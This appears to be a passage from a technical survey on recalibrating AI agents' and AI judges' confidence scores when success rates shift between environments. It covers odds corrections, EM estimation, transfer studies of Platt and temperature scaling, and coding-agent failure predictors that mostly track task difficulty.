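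Counting runs gives the same answer. Suppose 700 of 1,000 source runs succeed, and the calibrator assigns 80% confidence to 100 of them, of which 80 succeed. Those 100 runs include 80 of the 700 successes and 20 of the 300 failures. If only 250 of 1,000 target runs succeed, the same signal should appear, at the same rates, on about 29 successes and 50 failures, which is a success rate of about 36%.

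The table applies the formula to other confidences and other target success rates, always starting from a source where 70% succeed.

| Source confidence | 10% succeed | 25% succeed | 50% succeed | 90% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 48% | 73% | 89% | 99% |
| 80% | 16% | 36% | 63% | 94% |
| 60% | 7% | 18% | 39% | 85% |
| 30% | 2% | 6% | 16% | 62% |

An operator who accepts work with more than a 90% chance of success can change the threshold instead of the scores. Where 25% of runs succeed, a run needs a score of 98.4%, or source odds of 63 to 1, for its actual chance of success to reach 90%.

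In log-odds, the multiplication adds the same number to every score, here ln(1/7) = −1.95. This changes Platt scaling's constant b but not the slope. Like any Platt map with a positive slope, the correction leaves AUROC unchanged. It also has no effect on a confidence of exactly 0% or 100%, because multiplying odds of zero or infinity leaves them the same. Agents sometimes state such numbers, so an operator has to cap the raw scores, for instance at 1% and 99%, before fitting.

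### Estimating the new rate from a few labelled runs

The formula requires the target's success rate, which can be estimated directly by checking outcomes on a random sample of the new tasks. The sample should consist of different tasks, because repeated runs of one task tend to end the same way and add little information.

A small sample leaves the corrected confidence very uncertain. If 5 of 20 runs succeed, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 11% to 47%, and an 80% confidence could correct to between 18% and 60%. With 25 successes in 100 runs, the interval narrows to between 17% and 34%, and the corrected value lies between 27% and 47%. Even the 20-run estimate is much better than leaving the confidence at 80%.

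### Estimating it from unlabelled scores

Confidence scores come with every run, but checking outcomes takes a lot of work. In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published a way to estimate the new success rate from the scores alone. Their method, a form of expectation-maximization (EM), starts with the source's success rate as its first guess. It corrects every confidence as though the guess were right, then averages the corrected confidences to get the next guess. It repeats these two steps until the guess stops changing.

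In an invented example, a calibrator is fitted in an environment where 70% of runs succeed, and it gives each run either a 90% or a 40% chance of success. In that environment, 77% of the successful runs and 20% of the failed ones get 90%. The calibrator then scores 700 runs in a new environment, where nobody has checked the outcomes, and gives 90% to 240 of them and 40% to the other 460.

| Step | Guess going in | 90% becomes | 40% becomes | Average, the next guess |
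|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 90% | 40% | 57.1% |
| 2 | 57.1% | 84% | 28% | 46.8% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 77% | 20% | 39.7% |
| 10 | 26.7% | 58% | 9% | 26.3% |
| Final | 25.0% | 56% | 9% | 25.0% |

The final figures are right for a target where 175 of the 700 runs succeed, made up of 135 of the 240 runs scored 90% (56%) and 40 of the 460 runs scored 40% (9%). As the first step shows, simply averaging the calibrator's scores gives 57%, more than twice the true rate, because every score still has the old success rate built in. Stopping after three steps would also leave the estimate far from the true rate.

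Unlabelled runs carry less information than labelled ones. In this example, getting within 10 points of the true success rate with 95% confidence takes about 70 labelled runs or about 270 unlabelled ones. The gap widens quickly as the signal gets weaker. The calibrator above has an AUROC of 0.79, but if it gave the higher score to 60% of successes and 40% of failures (an AUROC of 0.60), the same precision would take about 2,400 unlabelled runs. No confidence signal from the web research agents had an AUROC above 0.60 halfway through a run, so EM is of little use on unfinished runs like those.

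Those counts also assume that the source figures of 77% and 20% are exact. If they came from 300 labelled source runs, they would add about 11 points of uncertainty to the estimate, and more unlabelled target runs would not reduce that uncertainty.

### Calibrate first, with a constant

EM treats the source probabilities as true, so errors in them carry over to the estimated rate. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2020) tested how much this matters on image classifiers by changing the mix of classes in the test images and comparing EM with newer methods that infer the change from a table of the classifier's past mistakes.

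Without calibration, the newer methods usually did better than EM. Temperature scaling did not reliably change that, but bias-corrected temperature scaling helped. It divides all the scores by one temperature and adds a separate constant for each class. With two classes, such as success and failure, this is the same as Platt scaling. On CIFAR-10 under the strongest shift, with 8,000 images for calibration, EM's error in estimating how much more or less common each class had become was 0.0069 after temperature scaling and 0.0002 after bias-corrected temperature scaling. The newer methods had errors of about 0.001.

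They also found that EM can go wrong depending on how the source rate is estimated. If the calibration map has no constant, counting the labels in the source data can give a different rate from averaging the calibrated predictions there. Suppose 70% of source runs succeed but the scores average 60%. If EM starts from 70%, its first update on unchanged data gives 60%, a fall in the success rate that never happened. In a test on eye scans, classifiers with temperature scaling lost between 64 and 92 points of accuracy when the researchers counted labels, and gained about two points when they averaged predictions. When the map included constants, the choice made no difference, because fitting them makes the average prediction match the observed rate.

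*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) proposes a replacement for EM that counts the classes among the most confident predictions, then works down through the less confident ones, updating the count after each. With bias-corrected calibration, it beat EM on both image collections tested, but the amount of calibration data mattered more. On handwritten digits under moderate shift, raising the number of calibration images from 500 to 1,500 cut EM's error by more than 80%, while switching from EM to the new method at 500 images cut the error by 28%. The new method also needs confident predictions to be almost always right, and agents often fail when they are confident.

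They also warn about using the estimated rates to correct the classifier's predictions. When they did this, accuracy rose slightly under extreme shift, but average recall over the classes fell. Otherwise, accuracy did not change significantly. Accuracy and recall depend only on which label the classifier picks, so these results don't show whether the corrected probabilities were better calibrated, which is what someone monitoring an agent would want to know.

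Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, measured the calibration of models that read a text and a list of options and return a probability for each option. They tested the models on five text collections whose class frequencies they changed by resampling. Because such a model has no training data for the task, there is no source rate to count. Iqbal and colleagues instead used the model's average prediction on a development set, which can be computed without labels.

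EM alone helped a little, lowering ECE for Jev, a commercial model, from 0.271 to 0.254 on a hate-speech collection. Fitting a bias-corrected map on labelled source examples before running EM on the unlabelled target lowered ECE to 0.071. On three collections where Jev was already well calibrated, EM had no statistically significant effect. Most of the improvement therefore came from using source labels to correct errors that existed before the shift. An operator who has labelled runs from the old environment should use them for a Platt fit before trying to estimate anything about the new one.

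All three studies changed the class mix by resampling labelled examples, so successes and failures, or their equivalents, looked the same before and after. EM relies on this. The results are a best case for agents, because a change of environment rarely affects only the success rate.

### Why one temperature cannot do this

Temperature scaling cannot move a confidence from one side of 50% to the other, which limited how much it helped on Humanity's Last Exam. It therefore could not have made the correction needed in the first example, from 80% down to 36%.

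Temperature scaling can still fail when some scores are below 50%. In the EM example, the scores are 90% and 40%, and the true success rates are 56% and 9%. The best single temperature is about 2.7, even when fitted on the target's own outcomes. It changes 90% to 70% and 40% to 46%, so the lower score moves further from its true rate. The average score becomes 54%, while the actual success rate is 25%.

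Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, had open-weight models fix bugs, repair security flaws and respond to code-review comments, writing each patch in a single response. Their confidence score was the lowest probability the model gave to any token in the patch. They compared temperature scaling with Platt scaling on this real data, using the two best models for each task. They fitted the maps on separate examples of the same task, so this was not a deliberate test of a changed success rate. But they judged the same patches by two standards, one much easier to meet than the other, so each map was tested at two different success rates.

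| Task | Model | Patch counts as a success if it | Success rate | ECE, temperature | ECE, Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs | CodeLlama-70B | matches the reference fix | 40.5% | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| | | moves the code closer to it | 66.8% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| | DeepSeek-Coder-33B | matches the reference fix | 38.0% | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| | | moves the code closer to it | 63.6% | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Security flaws | Llama-3.1-70B | moves the code closer to it | 31.2% | 0.18 | 0.05 |
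| | | passes the automatic checks | 72.9% | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| | DeepSeek-Coder-33B | moves the code closer to it | 30.3% | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| | | passes the automatic checks | 66.3% | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Review comments | CodeLlama-70B | matches the reference fix | 51.8% | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| | | moves the code closer to it | 72.4% | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| | Qwen2.5-72B | matches the reference fix | 46.0% | 0.09 | 0.19 |
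| | | moves the code closer to it | 71.0% | 0.14 | 0.20 |

On bugs, temperature scaling did well when about 65% of patches counted as successes and badly when about 40% of the same patches did, with the same raw scores. Platt scaling did well both times. Temperature scaling also can't raise a score from below 50% to above it. When 72.9% of Llama-3.1-70B's security patches passed the checks, temperature scaling left an ECE of 0.23, which is the gap between 72.9% and 50%, and a Brier score of 0.25, which is the score for stating 50% every time. The raw scores were probably very low, and temperature scaling could raise them no higher than 50%.

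Review comments are the exception, because temperature scaling had a lower ECE than Platt scaling there in every row. However, its scores covered only two to five of the ten confidence groups, compared with five to seven for Platt scaling, and its Brier score was worse for Qwen2.5-72B's exact matches (0.24 against 0.21). The examples used for fitting came from a different and noisier collection than the test set. One plausible explanation for Platt scaling's higher ECE is that the two collections had different success rates, since its constant reflects the success rate of the data used to fit it. If so, the constant needs the Bayes correction when the calibrator is applied to data with a different success rate.

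### When successes and failures look different

The correction assumes that only the success rate has changed. But an agent's success rate usually changes because the tasks have changed, and that can also alter the signals from successes and failures.

Harder tasks can fail in new ways. On easy repairs, an agent may fail mostly by hitting errors it can see, which lower its confidence. On hard ones, it may write a tidy patch that solves the wrong problem. Suppose that in the EM example failures get the higher score 40% of the time instead of 20%, while the true success rate is still 25%. EM can't distinguish the extra high scores from those of successful runs, so it estimates a success rate of 51%. Labelled runs would give the correct rate of 25%, but the formula would still assign a 56% chance of success to runs with the higher score, when 39% of them succeed.

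Successful runs can also change, particularly on longer tasks. Long successful runs have more steps, repaired errors and changes of plan, which a calibrator fitted on short runs treats as signs of failure. If successes in the example get the higher score 50% of the time instead of 77%, EM estimates a success rate of 13%, about half the true rate. Both changes could happen together and their effects could partly cancel out, so a plausible estimate doesn't prove that the assumption holds.

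A weaker and perhaps more realistic assumption is that the signals stay the same only when both the label and a second factor, such as a patient's demographic group, are fixed. Under this assumption, Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, treat each combination of label and factor as its own class and use EM to estimate how common each has become. In their tests on chest X-rays and colored digits, a model without the correction got steadily worse as the link between label and factor moved further from that in the source data, while the corrected model did better than models trained to ignore the factor.

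They don't discuss agents, but task difficulty could serve as the second factor. An operator could sort tasks by the time a skilled person would need, fit a calibrator within each band, and correct each band for its own success rate. This needs more labelled source runs, since every band must contain both successes and failures. It also can't help with tasks longer than any in the source, because there is no band for them.

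### Checking the assumption

The most direct check compares the confidence scores of target successes with those of source successes, and does the same for failures. About 100 labelled target runs are enough for a rough check, and an operator would label the same runs to estimate the success rate. With 25 successes and 75 failures, the share of successes at the higher score is uncertain by about 16 points either way, and the share of failures by about 9. A sample this size would reveal the jump in confident failures from 20% to 40% but could easily miss a change of 5 points.

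AUROC is another check because a prior shift does not change it. If it falls clearly, as on GPQA, the signals have changed and the correction will not be enough. The signals may have changed even if AUROC holds steady, and a Platt fit on the corrected scores can reveal that. If the correction worked, the slope should be close to 1 and the constant close to 0, within the sampling error of 100 runs.

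Unlabelled scores can rule the assumption out but never confirm it. In the example, the share of runs with the higher score must lie between 20%, if every run fails, and 77%, if every run succeeds. If 85% of the new runs get the higher score, no success rate could explain it. Any share inside the range fits some success rate perfectly, including the false 51%. Afrin and Shihab proved that this limit applies to label-free methods in general. It is therefore worth comparing EM's estimate with the success rate among the labelled runs. If they differ greatly, the signals have changed, and the operator should refit the whole map on target runs instead of adjusting its constant.

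## Recalibration maps for AI judges across 1,176 transfers

When an agent moves to a new environment, its operator can keep the old recalibration map, adjust it without labels, or fit a new one on a few local labels. Afrin and Shihab compared these options using thirteen language models as judges, which score whether an answer is correct. They fitted each map on a judge's scores in one of eight domains and applied it in the other seven. The study is the closest broad test of transferred maps, but it doesn't test agents, because a judge scores a single finished answer without taking steps or calling tools.

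### Nine ways to handle a new domain

The domains were math word problems, multiple-choice knowledge questions, reading comprehension, two kinds of yes-or-no question, summaries, short Python programs, and questions that invite common falsehoods. A small language model answered 40 items in each domain. The judge read the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and rated the correctness of the model's answer from 0 to 1.

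Eight open-weight judges with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters produced the main 448 transfers, with eight source domains per judge and seven targets per source domain. Four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters added 224, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 added 56. Repeating the main 448 with answers from a second generator model brought the total to 1,176.

Afrin and Shihab fitted each map on 24 source items and tested it on 24 target items. The other 16 target items formed a small local sample, which some methods used with labels and others without. The harm rate is the share of transfers in which a method's Brier score on the target was worse than that of the judge's raw scores. The Brier scores and ECE in the table are means over the main 448 transfers.

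| Method | Used from the target | Brier score | ECE | Harm rate | Harm rate, second generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | Nothing | 0.414 | 0.393 | | |
| Temperature | Nothing | 0.267 | 0.281 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Platt | Nothing | 0.362 | 0.371 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Isotonic | Nothing | 0.336 | 0.349 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| One temperature for the seven other domains | Nothing | 0.251 | 0.271 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
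| Platt with importance weights | 16 question texts | 0.362 | 0.371 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Platt with prior correction | 16 unlabelled scores | 0.437 | 0.439 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Temperature fitted on the target | 16 labels | 0.243 | 0.254 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Platt fitted on the target | 16 labels | 0.278 | 0.257 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

The paper's abstract compares a harm rate of 0.34 for Platt scaling fitted on the source with 0.09 for temperature scaling fitted on 16 target labels, so both the type of map and the origin of the labels differ. Using target labels lowered the harm rate from 0.34 to 0.12 for Platt scaling, but only from 0.13 to 0.09 for temperature scaling, a difference well within the margin of error. An operator without target labels could therefore have avoided most of the harm by fitting temperature scaling on the source instead of Platt scaling.

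Platt scaling transferred badly because its constant reflects the source's success rate and because it fits two parameters to only 24 items. In about a fifth of the source fits, the slope was almost zero, so the map gave every answer nearly the same probability. If 90% of the source answers were right, such a map assigns about 90% to every answer, which gives a Brier score of 0.57 on a target where 30% are right. A high temperature can pull scores no further than 50%, and assigning 50% to every answer gives a Brier score of 0.25.

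That limit explains much of temperature scaling's success here. The raw scores were so poor that stating 50% for every answer would have improved the mean Brier score from 0.414 to 0.250. A temperature from one other domain did worse than this 50% baseline, at 0.267, and the pooled temperature only matched the baseline. Only the temperature fitted on local labels did better, at 0.243. The low harm rates therefore show that very overconfident scores are easy to improve, but they don't show that the corrected probabilities were useful. The judges also ranked answers poorly, with a mean AUROC of 0.61, even though they could see the reference answer.

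Some of the raw error may come from the prompt, which asked how correct the answer was rather than how likely it was to be correct. A judge could reasonably give 0.5 to a half-right summary that the scoring rule counts as wrong.

### Better judges and more labels

Recalibration maps fitted on another domain did more harm to judges whose raw probabilities were better. The four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters had a mean raw Brier score of 0.299. Platt scaling fitted on another domain worsened that score by 0.018 on average and did harm in 55% of transfers, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the target domain improved it by 0.118.

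Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0.232. A borrowed Platt map worsened this to 0.284, while a local one improved it to 0.180 without making any transfer worse. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from one judge scoring 320 answers. But the models behind current agents are more like Claude than like a one-billion-parameter judge, so the main results may understate the risk of borrowing a Platt map for these agents.

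With more local labels, temperature scaling loses its advantage, as it did in most of the code-revision tests by Lin and colleagues. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) fitted maps to the combined verdicts of many judges. On one of its datasets, RewardBench, log loss was 0.022 with Platt scaling and 0.229 with a single temperature. A single temperature is therefore a sensible choice with 16 local labels or none, and Platt scaling becomes better as labels accumulate.

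A few labels can improve a map, but they aren't enough to guarantee a given accuracy. If all 16 answers in a local sample are right, the true accuracy could still be as low as 83% (the lower limit at 95% confidence). *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) studied confidence thresholds for accepting a model's decisions automatically. Thresholds chosen by the best estimate, with no safety margin, fell short of their promised accuracy in 147 of 190 evaluations, even when new data came from the same distribution. For Jev, the commercial decision model, a threshold set on English requests reached the promised 95% accuracy in only 8 of 51 other language versions.

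### Weighting the source cases

Importance weighting tries to make labelled source data stand in for the target by giving more weight to source cases that resemble it. The weight of a case x is

w(x) = (frequency of x in the target) / (frequency of x in the source).

Suppose the source has 80 short questions and 20 long ones, and the target has 20 short and 80 long. Each short question gets a weight of 0.25 and each long one a weight of 4, so the long questions have more influence on the fit. Afrin and Shihab prove that, for any map, the weighted loss on the source equals the loss on the target if the weights are exact.

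The result requires a pure covariate shift, as *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* assumes. The source must also contain every kind of input found in the target, an assumption that *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) states explicitly. If the source has no long questions, no weighting can show how the judge does on them.

In the eight real domains, the Brier score was 0.362 with or without the weights. Afrin and Shihab estimated the weights with a classifier that used wording to tell source questions from target questions. In the typical transfer it separated them perfectly, because domains such as coding and news have little wording in common. No source question looked much more like the target than any other, so they all got nearly equal weights.

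The researchers also tested their implementation on artificial domains built from the judges' real scores. In one test, low scores were right 75% of the time and high scores 25%, and the source had mostly high scores while the target had mostly low ones. Estimated weights lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, matching the exact weights. The failure on real domains therefore probably came from a lack of overlap, at least as measured by question wording. An agent that moves from customer service to coding would probably have the same problem, while one that moves between two online shops might not.

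The prior correction, which estimates the new success rate from unlabelled scores, was the only method that made the Brier score worse on average. It did improve the score, from 0.233 to 0.214, in an artificial domain where only the success rate changed. Afrin and Shihab conclude that real domains differ in more than their success rates.

That is probably true, but this experiment is weak evidence for it because each correction used only 16 unlabelled scores. When scores rank answers this poorly, estimating a success rate takes thousands of scores, so the correction would probably have failed whether or not the claim is true.

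### What unlabelled data cannot show

Two of the paper's theoretical results explain why it is so hard to predict whether a map will transfer. One is that the same accuracy gap, the difference between the share of right answers in the source and in the target, can occur with either perfect or very poor calibration.

Suppose a judge is perfectly calibrated in the source, where it gives half of the answers 75% and the other half 25%, so 50% are right overall. Target A is identical. In target B, the judge gives each score just as often, but only 25% of the answers scored 75% are right, and 75% of those scored 25% are. Accuracy is 50% in both targets, so the gap is zero in both, but the calibration error is zero in A and 50 points in B.

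The other result is a limit on methods without target labels, which a small example proves. Suppose every answer in the target looks the same to the judge and gets the same score, and either 25% or 75% of the answers are right. The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, so any method must assign the same probability in both. The safest choice is 50%, which is wrong by 25 points either way, no matter how many unlabelled answers are collected.

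Sixteen labels would nearly always settle the question. If 75% of the answers are right, the chance that at most 8 of 16 randomly chosen ones are right is under 3%. The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't mean that methods without labels always fail.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, had proved a similar result about estimating a classifier's accuracy. They note that the same unlabelled data can fit either a covariate shift or a prior shift, with different accuracy under each. Suppose a monitor gives half of the source runs a high score, and 80% of those succeed, against 20% of the runs with a low score. In a new environment, only 35% of runs get a high score. Under covariate shift, runs with each score succeed at the same rates as before, so 41% of the new runs succeed. Under prior shift, successes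 and failures get high scores as often as before, so only 25% of the new runs succeed, and a run with a high score has a 57% chance of success.

*Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) proves a similar result for prediction sets, which are lists of possible labels meant to include the right one with a chosen probability. Without target labels or further assumptions, a method that guarantees this probability must in the worst case produce lists too long to be useful.

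### The accuracy gap as a warning sign

A large accuracy gap can still be a warning. A map's calibration error is always at least the difference between the actual success rate and the mean corrected confidence. For a map that is right on average in the source, this gives

calibration error in the target ≥ accuracy gap − change in mean corrected confidence.

If accuracy falls from 80% to 50% and mean confidence falls only from 80% to 75%, the calibration error is at least 25 points. If mean confidence also falls to 50%, the formula shows only that the error is at least zero.

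Afrin and Shihab measured the accuracy gap on answers separate from the test set. In the main 448 transfers, the gap's correlation with the change in Brier score after Platt scaling was 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55). On the second generator's answers it was 0.09. When the gap and the test set shared labels, the main correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.44, so about 40% of that apparent relationship came from reusing the labels.

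The gap may have predicted harm poorly for reasons besides the one in the theorem. Each accuracy came from only 16 answers, so the estimated gap typically has a standard error of up to 18 points, which would weaken any real relationship. The gap also does not measure how bad the raw scores were, and a very bad judge can benefit from almost any map. The judge's raw Brier score on the 16 local answers predicted its score after recalibration better than the gap did, for both generators.

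In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) found that transferring a recalibration map between two datasets helped in one direction and hurt in the other. Llama-3.1-8B solved 82% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and 35% of those in GSMHard, a harder version. An isotonic map fitted on GSM8K lowered ECE on GSMHard by 0.209, while one fitted on GSMHard raised ECE on GSM8K by 0.189. The accuracy gap is 47 points in both directions, but the uncorrected model was already far better calibrated on GSM8K, so a strong correction could easily make its calibration worse there.

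Afrin and Shihab also turned the formula into a certificate of failure, a rule that uses labelled samples from both domains to declare, with 95% confidence, that a map's calibration error in the target domain exceeds a chosen tolerance. To allow for sampling error, the rule subtracts six safety margins from the estimated gap. With 16 labels per domain, each margin is 0.44, so they total about 2.7. An accuracy gap can't exceed 1, so the rule could not have declared a failure on these samples, and it didn't in any of 2,688 checks.

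The certificate improved slowly with larger samples. In simulations with 1,024 labels per domain and a tolerance of 0.10, it flagged 13% of the maps that exceeded the tolerance. At that sample size, the margins add up to 0.33, so the certificate flags a map only when the rest of the formula exceeds 0.43. It never overstated a map's error in the simulations, but not being flagged is no evidence that a map is safe. The labels are better used to fit a new map.

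### How far the judge results reach

The 1,176 transfers draw on only 640 answers, 40 for each combination of domain and generator, so many transfers share answers. With 24 test answers, a few chance results can decide whether a transfer counts as harmful. The 95% interval for the harm rate is 0.18 to 0.48 for Platt scaling and 0 to 0.24 for the local temperature. The ranking of the main methods stayed much the same across ten different splits of the items.

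Some of the labels are also doubtful. A small language model decided 65% of the labels for summaries, and using a fixed word-overlap rule for those instead changed about two thirds of all the summary labels. One judge gave no usable number for 21% of the answers, so those answers counted as a score of 0.5. Excluding them hardly changed the results.

The study also measured how recalibration affects a rule that accepts an answer when the judge's score is at least 0.5. Platt scaling fitted on the other domains cut the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37% and raised the average loss per answer from 0.507 to 0.728. Accepting no answers would have given an average loss of 0.5. Recalibration can therefore worsen decisions made at a fixed threshold even when it improves the average Brier score.

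Agent studies do not cover a comparable range of domains. Cao audited a success predictor on 4,989 coding runs, far more data per test, but nearly all the usable evidence comes from one benchmark. Repeating the audit on TerminalBench could not settle whether the predictor's success predictions for GPT-5 mini were still overconfident, because it made none there.

### When a borrowed map beats the local one

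Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, found that a map fitted on another domain sometimes did better than one fitted on the same domain. Their method corrects a model's confidence with Platt scaling, then rewrites the answer with hedging phrases, such as "probably", that match the corrected number. They tested it on five open-weight models and three question sets: MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge), SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common falsehoods). They fitted each map on 30% of one set and applied it to all three.

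The table shows how much the method reduced a version of ECE on two of the sets, based on the confidence expressed in the rewritten answers. The three sources of confidence were the original answer's wording, its token probabilities, and the agreement among 20 sampled answers.

| Tested on | Source of confidence | MMLU map | SQuAD map | TruthfulQA map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Wording | 21% | 43% (local) | 47% |
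| | Token probabilities | 39% | 51% (local) | 49% |
| | Agreement | 31% | 59% (local) | 57% |
| TruthfulQA | Wording | 12% | 35% | 40% (local) |
| | Token probabilities | 38% | 61% | 42% (local) |
| | Agreement | 34% | 50% | 45% (local) |

The borrowed map did better in three of the twelve comparisons, all of them between SQuAD and TruthfulQA. Yeh and colleagues suggest that when a model is only slightly overconfident on a question set, a local map has little error to learn from, and a map from a set where the model is more overconfident corrects more strongly. This could explain the token probability result, where overconfidence was 28 points on SQuAD and 23 on TruthfulQA, but not the agreement result, where it was 33 points on both.

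A simpler explanation is that SQuAD and TruthfulQA maps are almost interchangeable, so either can come out ahead by chance. The models' average accuracy was 56% on one and 49% on the other, and their overconfidence was similar. On MMLU, accuracy was 72% and overconfidence was smaller, and the MMLU maps were always the worst choice for the other two sets. Yeh and colleagues also found that a local map's advantage tended to grow with the difference in overconfidence between two sets.

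Every borrowed map in the table reduced the error on average, whereas Afrin and Shihab's borrowed Platt maps did harm in a third of transfers. The models were overconfident on all three of Yeh and colleagues' question sets, so a map from any of them corrected confidence in the right direction. Yeh and colleagues' figures are also averages over five models, which can hide cases where a borrowed map made an individual model's calibration worse.

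## What failure predictors for coding agents learn

A judge scores a finished answer, but operators often want to know during a run whether the agent will fail. A failure predictor is a program fitted on recorded runs with known outcomes. It reads a new run, or the start of one, and scores how likely the run is to fail. Published predictors often reach an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.94. Srinivasan and colleagues showed, using coding runs, that a predictor can reach such a figure by recognizing hard tasks.

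### Hard tasks and bad attempts

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, illustrate the difference with two repair tasks from Django, a web framework. The same agent tried each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor ignores what happens in each run and gives every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 for the easy task and 0.9 for the hard one. The 20 runs include ten failures and ten successes, so AUROC compares 100 pairs of one failed and one successful run, and here the failed run should have the higher score.

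| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 81 | 81 |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 | 4.5 |
| Easy task | Easy task | 9 | 4.5 |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 | 0 |

The total is 90 points, for an AUROC of 0.90. Within either task every pair is a tie, so AUROC there is exactly 0.50. Pooled AUROC counts all the pairs, while within-task AUROC counts only pairs in which the same agent attempted the same task. If w is the share of such pairs,

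pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × AUROC on all other pairs.

In the Django example w is 0.18, but it shrinks as the number of tasks grows. In one collection with ten attempts at each of 500 tasks, it was 0.0007. If a predictor on that collection went from guessing to perfectly ranking attempts at the same task, its pooled AUROC would rise by only 0.0003.

The Django predictor is also perfectly calibrated on these 20 runs. It would help an operator decide which tasks to give the agent, but not which attempt to stop.

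### Agents that tried the same task repeatedly

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues gathered four collections of runs in which agents had attempted the same tasks several times. The largest holds 80,036 runs by three Llama-3 models using SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model work in a code repository. Another holds 67,074 runs by Qwen3-Coder on tasks from 1,823 repositories. LiveClawBench covers 17 models and ten domains, and the fourth collection has two open-weight models attempting 500 SWE-bench tasks ten times each. Pooled AUROC compares pairs of runs, and more than 99.93% of these comparisons paired runs from different tasks or different models.

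The researchers fitted predictors on the text of each run's opening turns and on simple counts, such as errors and repeated actions, then tested them on tasks not used for fitting. For comparison, they gave each run a difficulty score, which was the same model's failure rate on the same task. The table shows the results for the Llama runs.

| Predictor | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
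| Difficulty score, ignoring the run | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| First 2 turns of the run | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

Within-task AUROC rose as the runs went on. Short runs drop out of the later rows, but within-task AUROC also rose in a fixed group of runs that lasted at least ten turns, from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. On the Qwen3-Coder runs, however, within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from two turns to twenty, while pooled AUROC was about 0.66 and the difficulty score reached 0.974.

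Agent capability may explain part of this difference. Among the 17 models on LiveClawBench, within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. These figures are noisy because that collection has only about 1,000 within-task pairs across all the models. But the Llama runs followed the same pattern: after ten turns, the figure was 0.636 for the smallest model and 0.569 for the largest. Stronger agents may make fewer of the visible mistakes that show a run is failing.

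On LiveClawBench, a predictor that used only the outcomes of the same model's other attempts at the task had a Brier score of 0.103. One that read only the current run scored 0.211, and one that used both scored 0.103. Once the success rate on a task was known, reading the run did not make the predicted probability more accurate, although it slightly improved the ranking.

These predictors would need to be much better at distinguishing failing runs from successful ones for early stopping to help. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget and simulated a monitor with a chosen within-task AUROC after five turns. Stopping runs early increased the number of tasks solved only when that AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. Similarly, Srinivasan and colleagues found that restarting coding runs early reduced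 the number of tasks solved.

### Difficulty scores against run-based predictors

Public leaderboards usually record a single attempt by each model at each task, so nobody can compare a model's attempts at the same task. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, studied this situation using 3,492 runs by seven models on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. They scored each issue's difficulty as the share of 16 other models that had failed it. Their predictors used the text of a run up to a given step, but not the issue description or the model's name.

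The next table covers the 2,840 runs that lasted more than 20 steps. Its last two columns split the pairs of runs on the same issue by whether the failed run came from the weaker or the stronger of the two models overall.

| Score | Pooled AUROC | Same issue, all pairs | Weaker model failed | Stronger model failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue difficulty | 0.924 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Model's overall failure rate | 0.567 | 0.724 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
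| Predictor, last eight steps | 0.624 | 0.604 | 0.678 | 0.415 |
| Predictor, all steps so far | 0.630 | 0.610 | 0.687 | 0.416 |

The predictors recognize weak models, which is why they seem to do better than chance within an issue, at about 0.61. When the stronger model failed and the weaker one succeeded, they ranked the pair wrongly more often than not. The predictors weren't given the model's identity, so they must have picked it up from how the model writes or works. Adding a predictor's score to the issue's difficulty and the model's failure rate changed pooled AUROC by −0.001, and the change was statistically equivalent to zero in all 18 versions tested.

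Most of these predictors were simple word-count models, and a more sophisticated predictor might extract more information from a run. An operator also couldn't use the difficulty score on new work, because it requires 16 other models to have tried the task first.

There is still a lot of variation for a better predictor to explain. In a separate set of repeated runs by two older Llama models, Shi and Assunção attributed 53% of the variation in outcomes to the issue and 42% to differences between runs of the same model on the same issue. If a predictor can't detect any of those differences between runs, its best estimate for a task the agent solves half the time is about 50% on every attempt.

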